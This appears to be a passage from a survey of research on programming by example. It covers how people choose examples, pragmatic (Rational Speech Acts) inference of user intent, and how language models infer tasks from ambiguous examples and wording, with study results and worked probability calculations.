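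A set of examples that starts with clear cases can still be adequate once it is finished. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, tested complete sets by asking 39 people, 25 of them with a computer science background, to teach a computer six operations on lists of numbers, with up to ten examples for each. They gave every set to five learning systems, including a small language model for code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and kept the result from whichever system did best. A program that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%.

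| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last number | 89% | 93% |
| Count the numbers | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first k numbers | 92% | 66% |
| Say whether the list is in order | 85% | 74% |

The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. A researcher who knew how the systems worked wrote examples that led to 100% accuracy on every operation. For finding the largest number, the researcher used three lists, while participants used between six and seven on average.

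The wrong programs that systems learned show which examples were missing. One person taught "in order" by labeling 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as ordered, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 as unordered. A system learned to check only whether the second number was at least as large as the first. Adding 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 as an unordered list would have ruled that out. Another person taught "last" with two lists, each four numbers long, and a system learned to return the fourth number.

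With only two examples, randomly generated lists led to significantly more accurate programs than people's own lists, in both groups. In the computer science group, this was true even when the random lists were similar in length to people's, so short lists can't be the whole explanation. People also preferred small, regular numbers. In the computer scientists' examples of ordered and unordered lists, three quarters of the numbers were below 9, so patterns could easily arise by accident.

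The task was hard for the participants because they got no feedback, and the instructions asked for few examples without explaining what kind of system would learn from them. The only language model in the study had 16 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a large current model would handle the same lists.

Lee (2017), in *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, found similar gaps when people could see whether the system had found a program. In an online study, 30 people completed five tasks by typing inputs, outputs and any steps in between. Lee counted 246 mistakes, although the numbers listed for the seven types add up to only 180. The most common mistake, with 92 cases, was leaving out a step the system needed. Another 29 were examples that fitted more than one program. One task was to keep the numbers not divisible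 by 4, starting from an example that turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5. That example also fits "not divisible by 2", and adding 2 to the input would distinguish the two rules. Eight people tried several times to resolve this ambiguity, and three of them gave up.

A wrong example can do more damage than a badly chosen one, which wastes effort. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, draws lessons from three systems that learned from demonstrations. One of them, a text editor called SMARTedit, kept track of the set of programs consistent with every demonstration. If a user made a slip in one demonstration, the set became empty and the user had to start again. Lau also reports that users rarely give more than a handful of examples. These observations come from user studies and informal feedback, without controlled comparisons. Still, they are a reason for caution about advice to "give more examples",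 since each added example is another chance to make a mistake. Some of Hocquette and colleagues' participants taught a different operation from the one described, such as keeping the first k numbers instead of dropping them. Removing the faulty examples helped, but the remaining ones were still often insufficient.

### Why people prefer typical cases

When Khan and colleagues asked participants why they hadn't started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. That works well with human learners. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to distinguish the English sounds "r" and "l" better when they heard exaggerated versions first.

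Clear cases can also be a sensible opening with a machine. Suppose a learner considers thresholds on any one of several properties and picks at random among the rules that fit. The teacher shows a positive example at position a and a negative one at position b on the property that matters, where the true threshold is ½. Let c be the total distance between the two examples on all the irrelevant properties. The learner's expected error is then

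((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c)),

which is smallest when b = 1 − a and

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2.

If there are no irrelevant properties, c is 0 and the best examples lie at the boundary. With ten properties in total, c is about 3 on average, and the best positions are 0.94 and 0.06. Examples that are far apart on the relevant property leave many possible thresholds on it, so a rule chosen at random from those that remain is more likely to use that property. As further examples eliminate the irrelevant properties, c shrinks and the best examples move inwards. By the fourth pair, the best positions under the formula are around 0.61 and 0.39.

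This account fits the people who worked inwards from the extremes, but it assumes that the irrelevant properties vary at random. On the toy instrument's diagonal, ink density rises exactly in step with jaggedness, so the musician could start with the clearest sketches and work towards the middle without eliminating the rule that uses only density.

People also choose examples for convenience, and Hocquette and colleagues point out that short lists of small numbers are easier to invent and check. Users can recognize an input that distinguishes two mappings only if they have the second mapping in mind. The musician who means jaggedness has little reason to think about ink, so her fourth diagonal sketch probably feels like useful confirmation.

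### What help can change

Advice during the task may help. Lee gave some participants messages with a guess at what they were trying to do and a suggested correction, while others saw only how many programs the system had found. Across the five main tasks, success averaged 88% with the detailed advice and 45% without it. On the hardest task, the average number of attempts fell from about 29 to 7.

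These figures cover only the people who finished. Of the 137 who reached the main tasks, 107 dropped out, and Lee warns that this may have biased the comparison. A follow-up with 133 people, using more elaborate messages, found no significant effect on completion or success. The first study also provides little evidence about choosing distinguishing inputs. When several programs fitted, both groups saw how many there were, and the detailed version added only a suggestion to provide more examples, without specifying which ones.

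Users can also show which part of an example matters. Zhou's LookHere system lets them point at or hold an object while teaching, and uses the hand to work out which part of the picture they mean. Among twelve people without machine learning experience, pointing raised the average score for how well the model's highlighted region matched the object from 0.139 to 0.605. It also increased teaching time from 67 to 104 seconds. Marking the object by clicking on each picture afterwards scored 0.716 but took about 20 minutes. Recognition accuracy was about the same with and without pointing, at 0.824 and 0.847, so testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the improvement.

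Zhou also planned to encourage variety with a live display of how much each new picture differs from those already stored, but had not yet tested it. This kind of variety can mislead. If the musician has stored only the two ends of the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5) is far from both but rules out no wrong mappings.

Sometimes it is best to let users avoid examples altogether. *Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to delete table rows only if more than a quarter of their values are missing. In a table with 20 columns, she could keep a row with five gaps and delete one with six. This is a good pair of near misses if the learner counts gaps, but a learner that looks at which columns are empty could draw a different conclusion from the same two rows. The paper's system lets users state such conditions in words alongside demonstrations, and asks about anything unclear. In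 a study with 38 people, it cut the time per task by 32% and 45% compared with two alternatives. The system also explained its programs step by step, so the study doesn't show how much of the saving came from letting users state conditions in words.

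## Inferring what the user meant from the examples they chose

A listener can learn something about what a user meant from the examples she could have chosen but didn't. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) illustrates this with three cartoon faces. One is plain, one wears glasses, and one wears glasses and a hat. If someone describes a face only as "glasses", most listeners will pick the face with glasses and no hat, because a speaker who meant the other one could have said "hat".

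A system that takes a *literal reading* of examples treats them only as constraints that the mapping must satisfy. In a *pragmatic reading*, the system also draws conclusions from the user's choice of these examples over others. The name comes from pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words strictly mean.

### The calculation for one circle

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical model of this kind of inference, the Rational Speech Acts framework. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, applied it to software that writes programs from examples. Let h be a rule the user might mean and u an example she might give. The framework defines two listeners and a speaker:

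- The *literal listener*, L₀, gives the same probability to every rule in the consistent set. L₀(h | u) is 1 divided by the number of rules that fit u, or 0 if h doesn't fit.
- The *informative speaker*, S₁, favours examples from which L₀ would recover the rule: S₁(u | h) = L₀(h | u) / (sum of L₀(h | u′) over all possible examples u′).
- The *pragmatic listener*, L₁, assumes that the user behaves like S₁ and works backwards: L₁(h | u) = S₁(u | h) / (sum of S₁(u | h′) over all possible rules h′).

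The last formula is Bayes' rule with all rules equally likely at the start.

Suppose the musician wants some shapes to play a bell, and the learner considers two rules, "circles only" and "any closed shape". She can show either a circle or a square as a shape that plays the bell, and she shows a circle.

| Probability | Circles only | Any closed shape |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ after a circle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
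| L₀ after a square | 0 | 1 |
| S₁ shows a circle | 1 | 1/3 |
| S₁ shows a square | 0 | 2/3 |
| L₁ after a circle | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The circle fits both rules, so L₀ gives each a probability of 1/2. The square fits only "any closed shape", so L₀ gives that rule a probability of 1. In S₁, a user who means "any closed shape" is therefore twice as likely to show the square as the circle, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A user who means "circles only" has to show the circle. Given a circle, L₁ therefore assigns "circles only" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

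For a series of examples, Pu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the speaker's successive choices, each conditioned on the examples already given. They illustrate this with a strip of four cells in which one unbroken run is filled. A user marks the two middle cells as filled. Four runs fit, so L₀ gives each 25%. L₁ gives 31% to the run that covers only those two cells and between 19% and 28% to each of the longer ones. The lead is small, but a program that displays only its best guess would show the two-cell run.

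A pragmatic reading doesn't help if the user's choice would have been equally likely under every rule, as with the three sketches on the toy instrument's diagonal. S₁ gives those sketches the same probability whether the musician meant jaggedness, ink density or a mixture, so seeing them doesn't change the probabilities L₁ assigns to the rules.

### Users who choose differently

The 3/4 depends on an assumption about how the musician chooses. If she instead picks at random among the shapes that fit her rule, and she means "any closed shape", she shows a circle half the time rather than a third. The probability of "circles only" after she shows a circle is then only 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

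She might also draw whatever shape comes to mind, regardless of the rule, and then tell the instrument whether it should play a bell. A circle is then equally likely under both rules and gets a bell under both, so the right probability is 1/2, which is what L₀ gives. The pragmatic listener still gives 3/4, so it is overconfident about both of these users.

The 2/3 case is a small instance of what the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called the *size principle*. If examples come at random from the inputs that a rule covers, and the rule covers |h| inputs, then any particular series of n fitting examples has probability

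(1 / |h|)ⁿ.

Narrow rules therefore gain on broad ones with every example that fits both. Suppose the musician shows three circles and could have shown a square each time. The size principle gives "circles only" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9, or 89%. The pragmatic listener gives it 1 / (1 + 1/27) = 27/28, or 96%. If her choices have nothing to do with the rule, the correct probability is still 50%, and the pragmatic listener's error has grown from 25 percentage points after one circle to 46 after three.

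An instrument that only follows its best guess would do the same thing at 3/4 as at 2/3. The difference matters if it uses the probability to decide something, such as whether to check with the musician. If it checks whenever it is less than 70% sure, it won't check at 3/4, but it should if the musician picks fitting shapes at random, because the probability is then 2/3.

### Tests with grids and regular expressions

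Pu and colleagues tested both listeners with 48 people recruited online. Participants saw patterns of coloured chickens, coloured pigs and plain pebbles on a 7-by-7 grid. They tried to get a program to reproduce each pattern by placing a few of its symbols on an empty grid. The program chose among 17,976 patterns and displayed its best guess after every symbol. Each person conveyed ten patterns to the literal version and the same ten to the pragmatic version. Participants knew the two versions only as a white robot and a blue robot.

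Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic version, and 77% found it easier. Several commented that they marked the corners or outline of a pattern for the pragmatic version. With the literal version, they also had to place pebbles outside the pattern to show where it stopped.

Another sensible preference among patterns might have helped nearly as much. In a simulation, Pu and colleagues replaced L₁ with a listener that had a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols, and the average number of examples needed rose from 3.34 to 3.8. The simulated user was S₁, the user L₁ assumes, so the comparison favoured L₁.

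Vaithilingam and colleagues moved the test to *regular expressions*, patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, 0{2}1+ matches two zeros followed by one or more ones. Thirty people, mostly graduate students, each tried to convey four expressions to both versions of a program that chose among 350 expressions. Half of the people could give only strings that match the expression, and the other half could also give strings that don't.

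| Examples allowed | Pragmatic version | Literal version |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 tasks completed | 29 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The literal version did poorly in the first condition because matching strings can't rule out a broader expression. The expression [01]* matches every string of zeros and ones, so it stays in the consistent set no matter how many matching strings the user adds. Non-matching strings can remove it, but participants found these harder to think of. Across both conditions, participants used an average of 3.14 examples with the pragmatic version and 5.46 with the literal one. That is about 42% fewer, not the 57% given in the paper's abstract.

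Five participants blamed themselves when the literal version failed, although all five conveyed the same expression to the pragmatic version. Six wanted to enter a string again, one of them to emphasise it. Repeating a string doesn't change a literal reading, but under the size principle it adds evidence if the user chose the string independently each time.

These results overstate the advantage over a well-designed conventional tool, because the literal version picked at random among the expressions that fitted. Many existing tools prefer the shortest program, but here that would always have been [01]*. FlashFill's more detailed ranking would have been a stronger baseline.

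### Making the calculation cheaper

L₁ has to consider every rule the user might have meant and every example she might have given. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the computation, which is why the studies used such small sets of programs. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) do most of this computation in advance and store the result as one ranking of all programs. When the user gives examples, a fast conventional method finds programs that fit them, and the system returns the one that ranks highest.

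For a single example, they prove that a fixed ranking can order the fitting programs exactly as L₁ does. L₀ gives the same probability to every rule that fits an example, so among those rules S₁ differs only in the sum it divides by. Call this sum

T(h) = sum of L₀(h | u) over all possible examples u.

L₁ assigns higher probability to rules with a smaller T, whatever the example. In the circle case, T is 1/2 for "circles only" and 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for "any closed shape", which gives the 3 to 1 odds in the table. With one example, a pragmatic reading amounts to an inductive bias that the designer can calculate from the possible rules and examples instead of writing it by hand.

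When the user gives several examples, L₁ may rank one program above another for some sets of examples and below it for others, so no fixed ranking can always agree with L₁. Pu and colleagues approximate L₁ with a single ranking, which they build by simulating exchanges between S₁ and L₁ and combining L₁'s rankings.

In a test with eight people and 3,500 regular expressions, too many for L₁ to handle at interactive speed, the ranking method succeeded in 30 of 32 tasks and the literal version in 21. The researchers also tried two ways of building the ranking on the examples that people had given to the pragmatic versions in the two earlier studies. The one that did better on the grid patterns recovered 87% of them, compared with 92% for L₁, but only 28% of the regular expressions. The other recovered 68% of the regular expressions, compared with 82% for L₁. The better ranking in each domain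 ran over 100 times faster than L₁, but a designer would have to test both to find it.

A neural network can learn to make the inference without a stored ranking. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, trained one on examples chosen by a simulated informative speaker. Eleven people used three versions of the system to convey a total of 340 regular expressions from a much richer language. The network trained on the simulated speaker's examples was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than one trained on random examples, and about as accurate as one that had learned from examples written by people.

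The shortcut that takes the least computation may also suit how people choose examples. In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) split each grid pattern into parts, such as its left edge and its colouring, and inferred each part separately. On examples that people had given to the literal version, a literal listener that inferred the parts separately recovered more patterns than one that considered whole patterns. The researchers suggest that this is because people may convey one feature at a time.

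### When the system misjudges the user

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn that a system may not know whether a person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot has to work out from someone's route whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who isn't teaching takes the grass or the pavement equally often if both are allowed. If she takes the pavement, the probability that grass is forbidden is 2/3, by the same calculation as for the user who picks a fitting shape at random. A person who is teaching always takes the grass if it is allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes from one walk on the pavement that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is much too strong if the person wasn't teaching.

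Their argument covers any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, U. Let H₀ be a person who simply does the task and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a person who adapts to R₀ by teaching, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle one holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. So treating an ordinary person as a teacher never gives a better result than treating a teacher as an ordinary person.

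Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on routes recorded from 60 people in simple grid worlds, where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a later learner did. R₀ inferred the safe colours at least as accurately as R₁ even from the people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant.

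One reason may be that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the non-teaching model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, R₁'s accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than R₀'s, so other differences between people and the model must have mattered too. Giving R₁ a mixed model that predicted people's routes better didn't help, because a model can predict behaviour well overall and still distinguish poorly between goals.

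This seems to contradict the synthesis studies, but the comparisons differ. The R₀ that Milli and Dragan call "literal" differs from L₀ because it already assumes that people's behaviour depends on their goals. That is why R₀ reaches 2/3 in the grass example, where L₀ would stay at 1/2. The grid and regular-expression studies compared L₁ with L₀ and had no listener based on the size principle, so they don't show whether people gain anything from the step from 2/3 to 3/4. Their participants also saw the program's guess after each example and could adjust, whereas the people in the grid worlds couldn't learn how either robot would interpret their routes. The size principle is probably the safer assumption for a system that knows little about its users and gives them no feedback.

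### Learning how far to trust a speaker

A system that works with the same person repeatedly could learn how much to infer from her choices. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models do this in a block-building game. The game uses instructions instead of examples, but it also depends on what the speaker leaves out. For instance, the speaker might ask for a stack of three red blocks, then ask for another stack without giving its colour. People usually assume that the missing colour or number is the same as for the previous structure.

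Each model received 20 instructions from each of two speakers, and 12 of each speaker's instructions left out a colour or a number. The usual assumption about the missing detail was always right for Pia, the pragmatic speaker, but right in only four of the 12 cases for Lisa, the literal speaker. After every attempt, the model was shown the structure the speaker had meant.

| Model | Followed the usual assumption with Pia | Followed it with Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa (four-point scale) |
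|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 |

None of the models had seen examples of how to fill the gaps. All three remained confident with Lisa when her instructions were complete, so they hadn't come to distrust everything she said. But Claude barely adapted to her, and Gemini's mistrust carried over to Pia when Lisa came first. The researchers compared the models with people who had done the same task in an earlier study. People distinguished more sharply than any of the models between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions, and few of them showed lasting mistrust like Gemini's.

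In a second experiment, models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. A model that guesses with probability p of being right can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points. Asking first earns 5 points if the model then builds correctly, so it should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. That makes the best strategy simple: always guess with Pia, and ask Lisa about every gap.

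No model came close to doing both. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked questions about an average of 11.75 of Pia's 20 instructions and 12 of Lisa's, and built 85.6% correctly. Claude asked about 8.5 of Pia's and 9.5 of Lisa's, and built 89.4% correctly. Gemini and Claude wasted points on questions to Pia, because they could have filled the gaps in her instructions themselves.

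In the earlier study, the 40 people who asked any questions, half of the sample, did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking and got no answers, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the models'. Still, they varied how often they asked depending on the speaker. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

### Words as a prior

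The sentence "jagged shapes should sound brighter" settles what the three diagonal sketches leave open on either reading. One way to use it is to let the examples decide which rules are possible and the words decide which of those is most likely:

P(h | examples, words) ∝ P(h | words) if h fits every example, and 0 otherwise.

The words then act as a prior for this particular task, which is more reliable than a prior meant for all tasks. Pu and colleagues (2020) mention a system similar to FlashFill that avoided fixed text where it could. When a user turned "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman", the system took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". If the user could add "put Mr before the surname", fixed text would become the more likely explanation.

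Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Neural Program Synthesis from Multimodal Specifications*, built this idea into a system for regular expressions. A neural network reads the description and scores possible expressions, which the search builds piece by piece. For each unfinished expression, the system calculates the best score that any completion could reach, and it always works next on the one with the highest such score. The first finished expression that fits all the examples is therefore the highest-scoring one that fits. The system also drops an unfinished expression as soon as no completion could fit the examples. For example, if the user has said that "01" must not match, it drops "0 or something else, followed by 1", because that expression matches "01" however the undecided part is filled in.

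The system found the intended expression for 60.8% of the problems in one test set and 48.8% in another, roughly 7 to 10 percentage points better than earlier methods. The highest-scoring expression can still be wrong, since the network may interpret the description incorrectly.

Examples settle cases that the description leaves open. Ye (2021) discusses a question from the programming site Stack Overflow, where someone wanted an expression for certain decimal numbers. The description left it unclear whether a number could start with the decimal point, as in .12345, but the examples made this clear. An earlier system by the same group, which also combined descriptions with examples, solved 56% of 62 such questions.

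Words can also pull against a pragmatic reading. Suppose the musician shows a circle and says "shapes with no gaps", and a language model takes this to mean "any closed shape" with probability 0.8. With a literal reading of the circle, that probability stays at 0.8. With a pragmatic reading, it falls to

(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1) = 4/7,

or about 57%. That is probably too low, because someone who has just stated her rule has less need to choose a revealing example and may show a circle only as an illustration.

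Ye and colleagues' system uses the user's description only to choose among rules that fit the examples. If a user accidentally marks .12345 as a valid number, the search discards the rule she wants, even if she clearly wrote that every number must start with a digit.

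## Giving examples to a large pretrained model

Unlike Ye and colleagues' search, prompting a large language model with examples doesn't guarantee a result that fits all of them. The model continues the text that contains the examples, and its answer can contradict them. The user can therefore make an occasional mistake in her examples and still get the result she wants, but she can't assume that the model will follow even the cases she showed it.

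The model also brings far more knowledge to the task than FlashFill or a touchpad instrument. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes a model that received three pairs, "NY" with "New York", "CA" with "California" and "AK" with "Alaska", and wrote a program containing a table of state names. The table included Alabama, which was not in any of the pairs. The pairs only had to indicate which table the user wanted, and the model supplied the rest from its training.

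### Selecting a task the model already represents

In-context examples seem to work mostly in this way, by selecting among tasks the model already represents. Bayes' rule gives a rough description:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, task)

P(task) is how plausible the task is before any examples, and each later term measures how well one example fits the task. With only a few examples, P(task) has a large influence, so the task the model infers depends heavily on its inductive bias. The later terms are rarely zero, so an example that doesn't fit a task makes that task less likely without ruling it out.

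In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this selection inside models. They studied attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier parts of a prompt, and converted each head's output into the words it most strongly promotes. For a prompt about antonyms, some heads promoted words such as "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. They call a head a *lexical task head* for a given prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words describing the task.

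Other heads retrieve possible answers. For Japan, these might include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos", and the task heads help the model choose the capital. If the task signal is too weak, the model may give a loosely associated answer instead. Asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gave the name of the film instead of the intended answer, Dodge.

On average, 73% of the task heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt contained examples or a written instruction. Adding examples tended to activate more task heads, and to activate them more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy tended to be higher when more task heads were active or their activation was stronger. Yang and colleagues also averaged the heads' activity over prompts that the model had answered correctly, amplified it, and inserted it into the model as it processed prompts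 it had answered incorrectly. This corrected some of the answers, so the heads influence the model's output. The effect varied a lot between tasks, and models also represent tasks in other ways.

A misleading example can make a model more likely to perform the wrong task. One prompt contained the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile". The intended task was to name each product's producer. Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so its pair also fits naming each product's country, and the model answered "America".

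A literal reading would not have allowed this, because "Siri: Apple" already rules out the country task. The probabilities below, which are invented, show how a model that tolerates exceptions could still be torn between the two:

| Probability of the pair | If the task is producer | If the task is country |
|---|---|---|
| "Siri: Apple" | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| "Hwasong-6: North Korea" | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Both pairs | 0.045 | 0.045 |

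The second pair is improbable under the producer task because producers are usually companies. If both tasks start out equally plausible, they remain equally plausible after the two pairs. Replacing the second pair with "Gmail: Google", with the same probabilities as "Siri: Apple", would make the producer task 324 times as likely as the country task.

To test the effect, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing misleading pairs with control prompts that had the same number of pairs and asked about the same products. They counted the active heads for each task and measured the strength of their output. The misleading prompts tended to activate fewer producer heads, and less strongly, while the country heads became more active. The study covered 13 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but the main results, including this comparison, come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a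 fairly small model. Yang and colleagues call the evidence on competing tasks exploratory. They found that the country signal accompanies misleading prompts, but did not show that it causes the wrong answers.

They repeated the comparison with a task that needs no factual knowledge. The model saw short lists of numbers, each paired with one number from the list, and had to work out that the rule was "choose the even number". With the examples

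[2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4,

only the intended rule fits, and accuracy was 94%. With the examples

[2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4,

"choose the first number" fits as well, and accuracy fell to 0%. The two prompts differ only in the order of two numbers.

A model that chose the first number would have followed its examples perfectly, though Yang and colleagues count the 0% as failure. A model equally likely to apply "first" or "even" should have been right about half the time, so the score suggests that this one strongly favored "first". A user who meant "even" would discover this only on a list that begins with an odd number.

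### How many examples it takes

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) presents an early test of this kind of ambiguity. Each sentence in the test has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The model has to label new sentences X or Y, even though it may be unclear which feature determines the label.

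When the instruction left out the relevant category and the prompt contained one example labelled X and one labelled Y, people and many models scored about 50%, as they would by guessing. But people got every answer right when the label depended on whether the sentence contained "not", although nobody had told them to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable and that models don't share this bias. A user who relies on such a preference may not realise that her examples fit more than one rule.

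More examples help if the two features vary independently. After the first example, each new one then has a 1 in 2 chance of separating the two possible tasks, so the probability that both still fit after n examples is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

The probability that both tasks still fit is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. But if the features go together in 95% of sentences, the probability after 20 examples is still 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The three sketches on the toy instrument's diagonal are the extreme case.

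With up to 20 examples, text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, did significantly better than people. But every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which would make no mistakes once the examples had made the task clear. Large models did well only if they had also been trained on human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues improved models without that training by fine-tuning them on a small number of ambiguous prompts. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts didn't have the same benefit, so models seem to need practice with ambiguity to learn to handle it.

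### From poor results to strong ones

Two years later, Li and Ellis tested whether language models could replace systems like FlashFill. Models with only general training, including GPT-4, were poor at writing programs from examples alone. Li and Ellis then fine-tuned an open coding model on problems that another language model had invented. They sampled many programs for each problem, ran them on the user's examples, discarded those that failed, and picked at random from the rest. This restores the guarantee, missing when a model is only prompted, that the program fits the user's examples. The filtering was also necessary because the fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt and usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts.

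On a difficult set of text-editing problems, this method got every hidden test right for 82% of problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill. For 88% of problems, at least one of the sampled programs was correct. So for 6% of problems, the system sampled a correct program but returned another that also fitted the examples. An extra example that distinguishes the two programs could fix those cases, but more samples wouldn't.

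The fine-tuned models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A smaller version scored 76% after training on problems like those in the test, but 59% after training on an easier set. Another version wrote programs to reproduce clean computer drawings, but when Li and Ellis gave it hand drawings, most of its programs didn't match them.

Realistic training problems can produce a worse model than artificial ones. In *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer sound laws, the regular changes that turn words in an ancestral language into words in its descendants. They tested the models on 85 laws, with a median of 16 word pairs each. Models trained on real sound laws from other languages passed an average of 39.1% or 50.5% of the tests, depending on which ancestral language supplied the training words. A model trained on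 artificial laws and invented but pronounceable words passed 59.1%. Naik and colleagues suspect that the real laws were too uniform and gave the models harmful biases.

These results describe older models, and current ones may not have the same weaknesses. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, tests rule induction directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

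But a puzzle's designer chooses examples that are meant to be enough to identify the answer. Tamkin and colleagues note that researchers generally design benchmarks carefully to make the task clear. Everyday users take less care and may not know which details they need to settle. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 shows that the rule a model infers is usually the one the designer intended. That doesn't help when users give the same examples but mean different things, as the two musicians do.

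### Examples that lose to the wording

Most prompts contain words as well as examples, and the two can point to different tasks. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) describe three programming problems whose descriptions were ambiguous but included an example that pointed to one reading. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to write programs for each description. They ran the programs on test inputs to see which ones behaved alike, and checked whether each program reproduced the included example.

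| Description | Reading that fits the example | Programs that followed it | Change to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "repeating" connections in a graph | Delete every copy of a connection that appears more than once | 0% | Keep only connections that appear exactly once |
| Swap the case of all letters, replace all vowels | Do both, in that order | 10% | Add "Additionally" before the second step |
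| Find the surface area of a pyramid from its height | Measure height along the slope | 0% | Specify the slant height |

In the first problem, all 20 programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, although the example showed that no copies should remain. After the change in wording, every program for all three problems was correct.

The model may have ignored the examples or failed to work out what they implied. The pyramid problem is hard because the solver has to try different formulas to find which height produces the number in the example. But in the graph problem, running the program on the example would have been enough to expose the mistake.

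Jia and colleagues chose these three problems as illustrations, so they don't show how often models disregard examples. A broader experiment gives some idea of what better wording can achieve. It used three models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, on two sets of short Python problems. The researchers' system, SpecFix, looked for descriptions that led to disagreeing programs or to programs that failed the included examples, and rewrote those descriptions. It changed about 24% of them. On these, the average share of correct programs rose by about 15 percentage points, a relative gain of roughly a third. Over all the problems, the gain was about 3.6 points. (The paper gives 4.3% and calls it an absolute increase, but its own results show that this is the relative figure.)

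Most of the benefit seems to come from making the descriptions match the examples. In a test with GPT-4o, rewriting descriptions only to match the examples improved the success rate by 4.2%, rewriting them only to reduce disagreement between programs improved it by 0.9%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%.

Asking a model to find and rewrite ambiguous descriptions by itself lowered accuracy for all three models on both sets of problems. GPT-4o rewrote more than 80% of the descriptions in one set, so it evidently classified far too many as ambiguous. SpecFix had the advantage of examining how programs behaved before it changed the text.

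### When every attempt agrees

A user who suspects her request is ambiguous might run it several times and compare the results. The coding experiments in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* show why this is a weak check. The researchers took 378 short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and altered each in three ways: one version was ambiguous, one lacked a requirement, and one had contradictory requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote ten programs for each version. The researchers ran all ten on the benchmark's test inputs and counted them as behaving the same if their outputs never differed.

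In this test, all ten programs agreed on 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks. On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten agreed on a program that did not do what the problem's author wanted. With the original descriptions, this happened on 10% to 16% of tasks.

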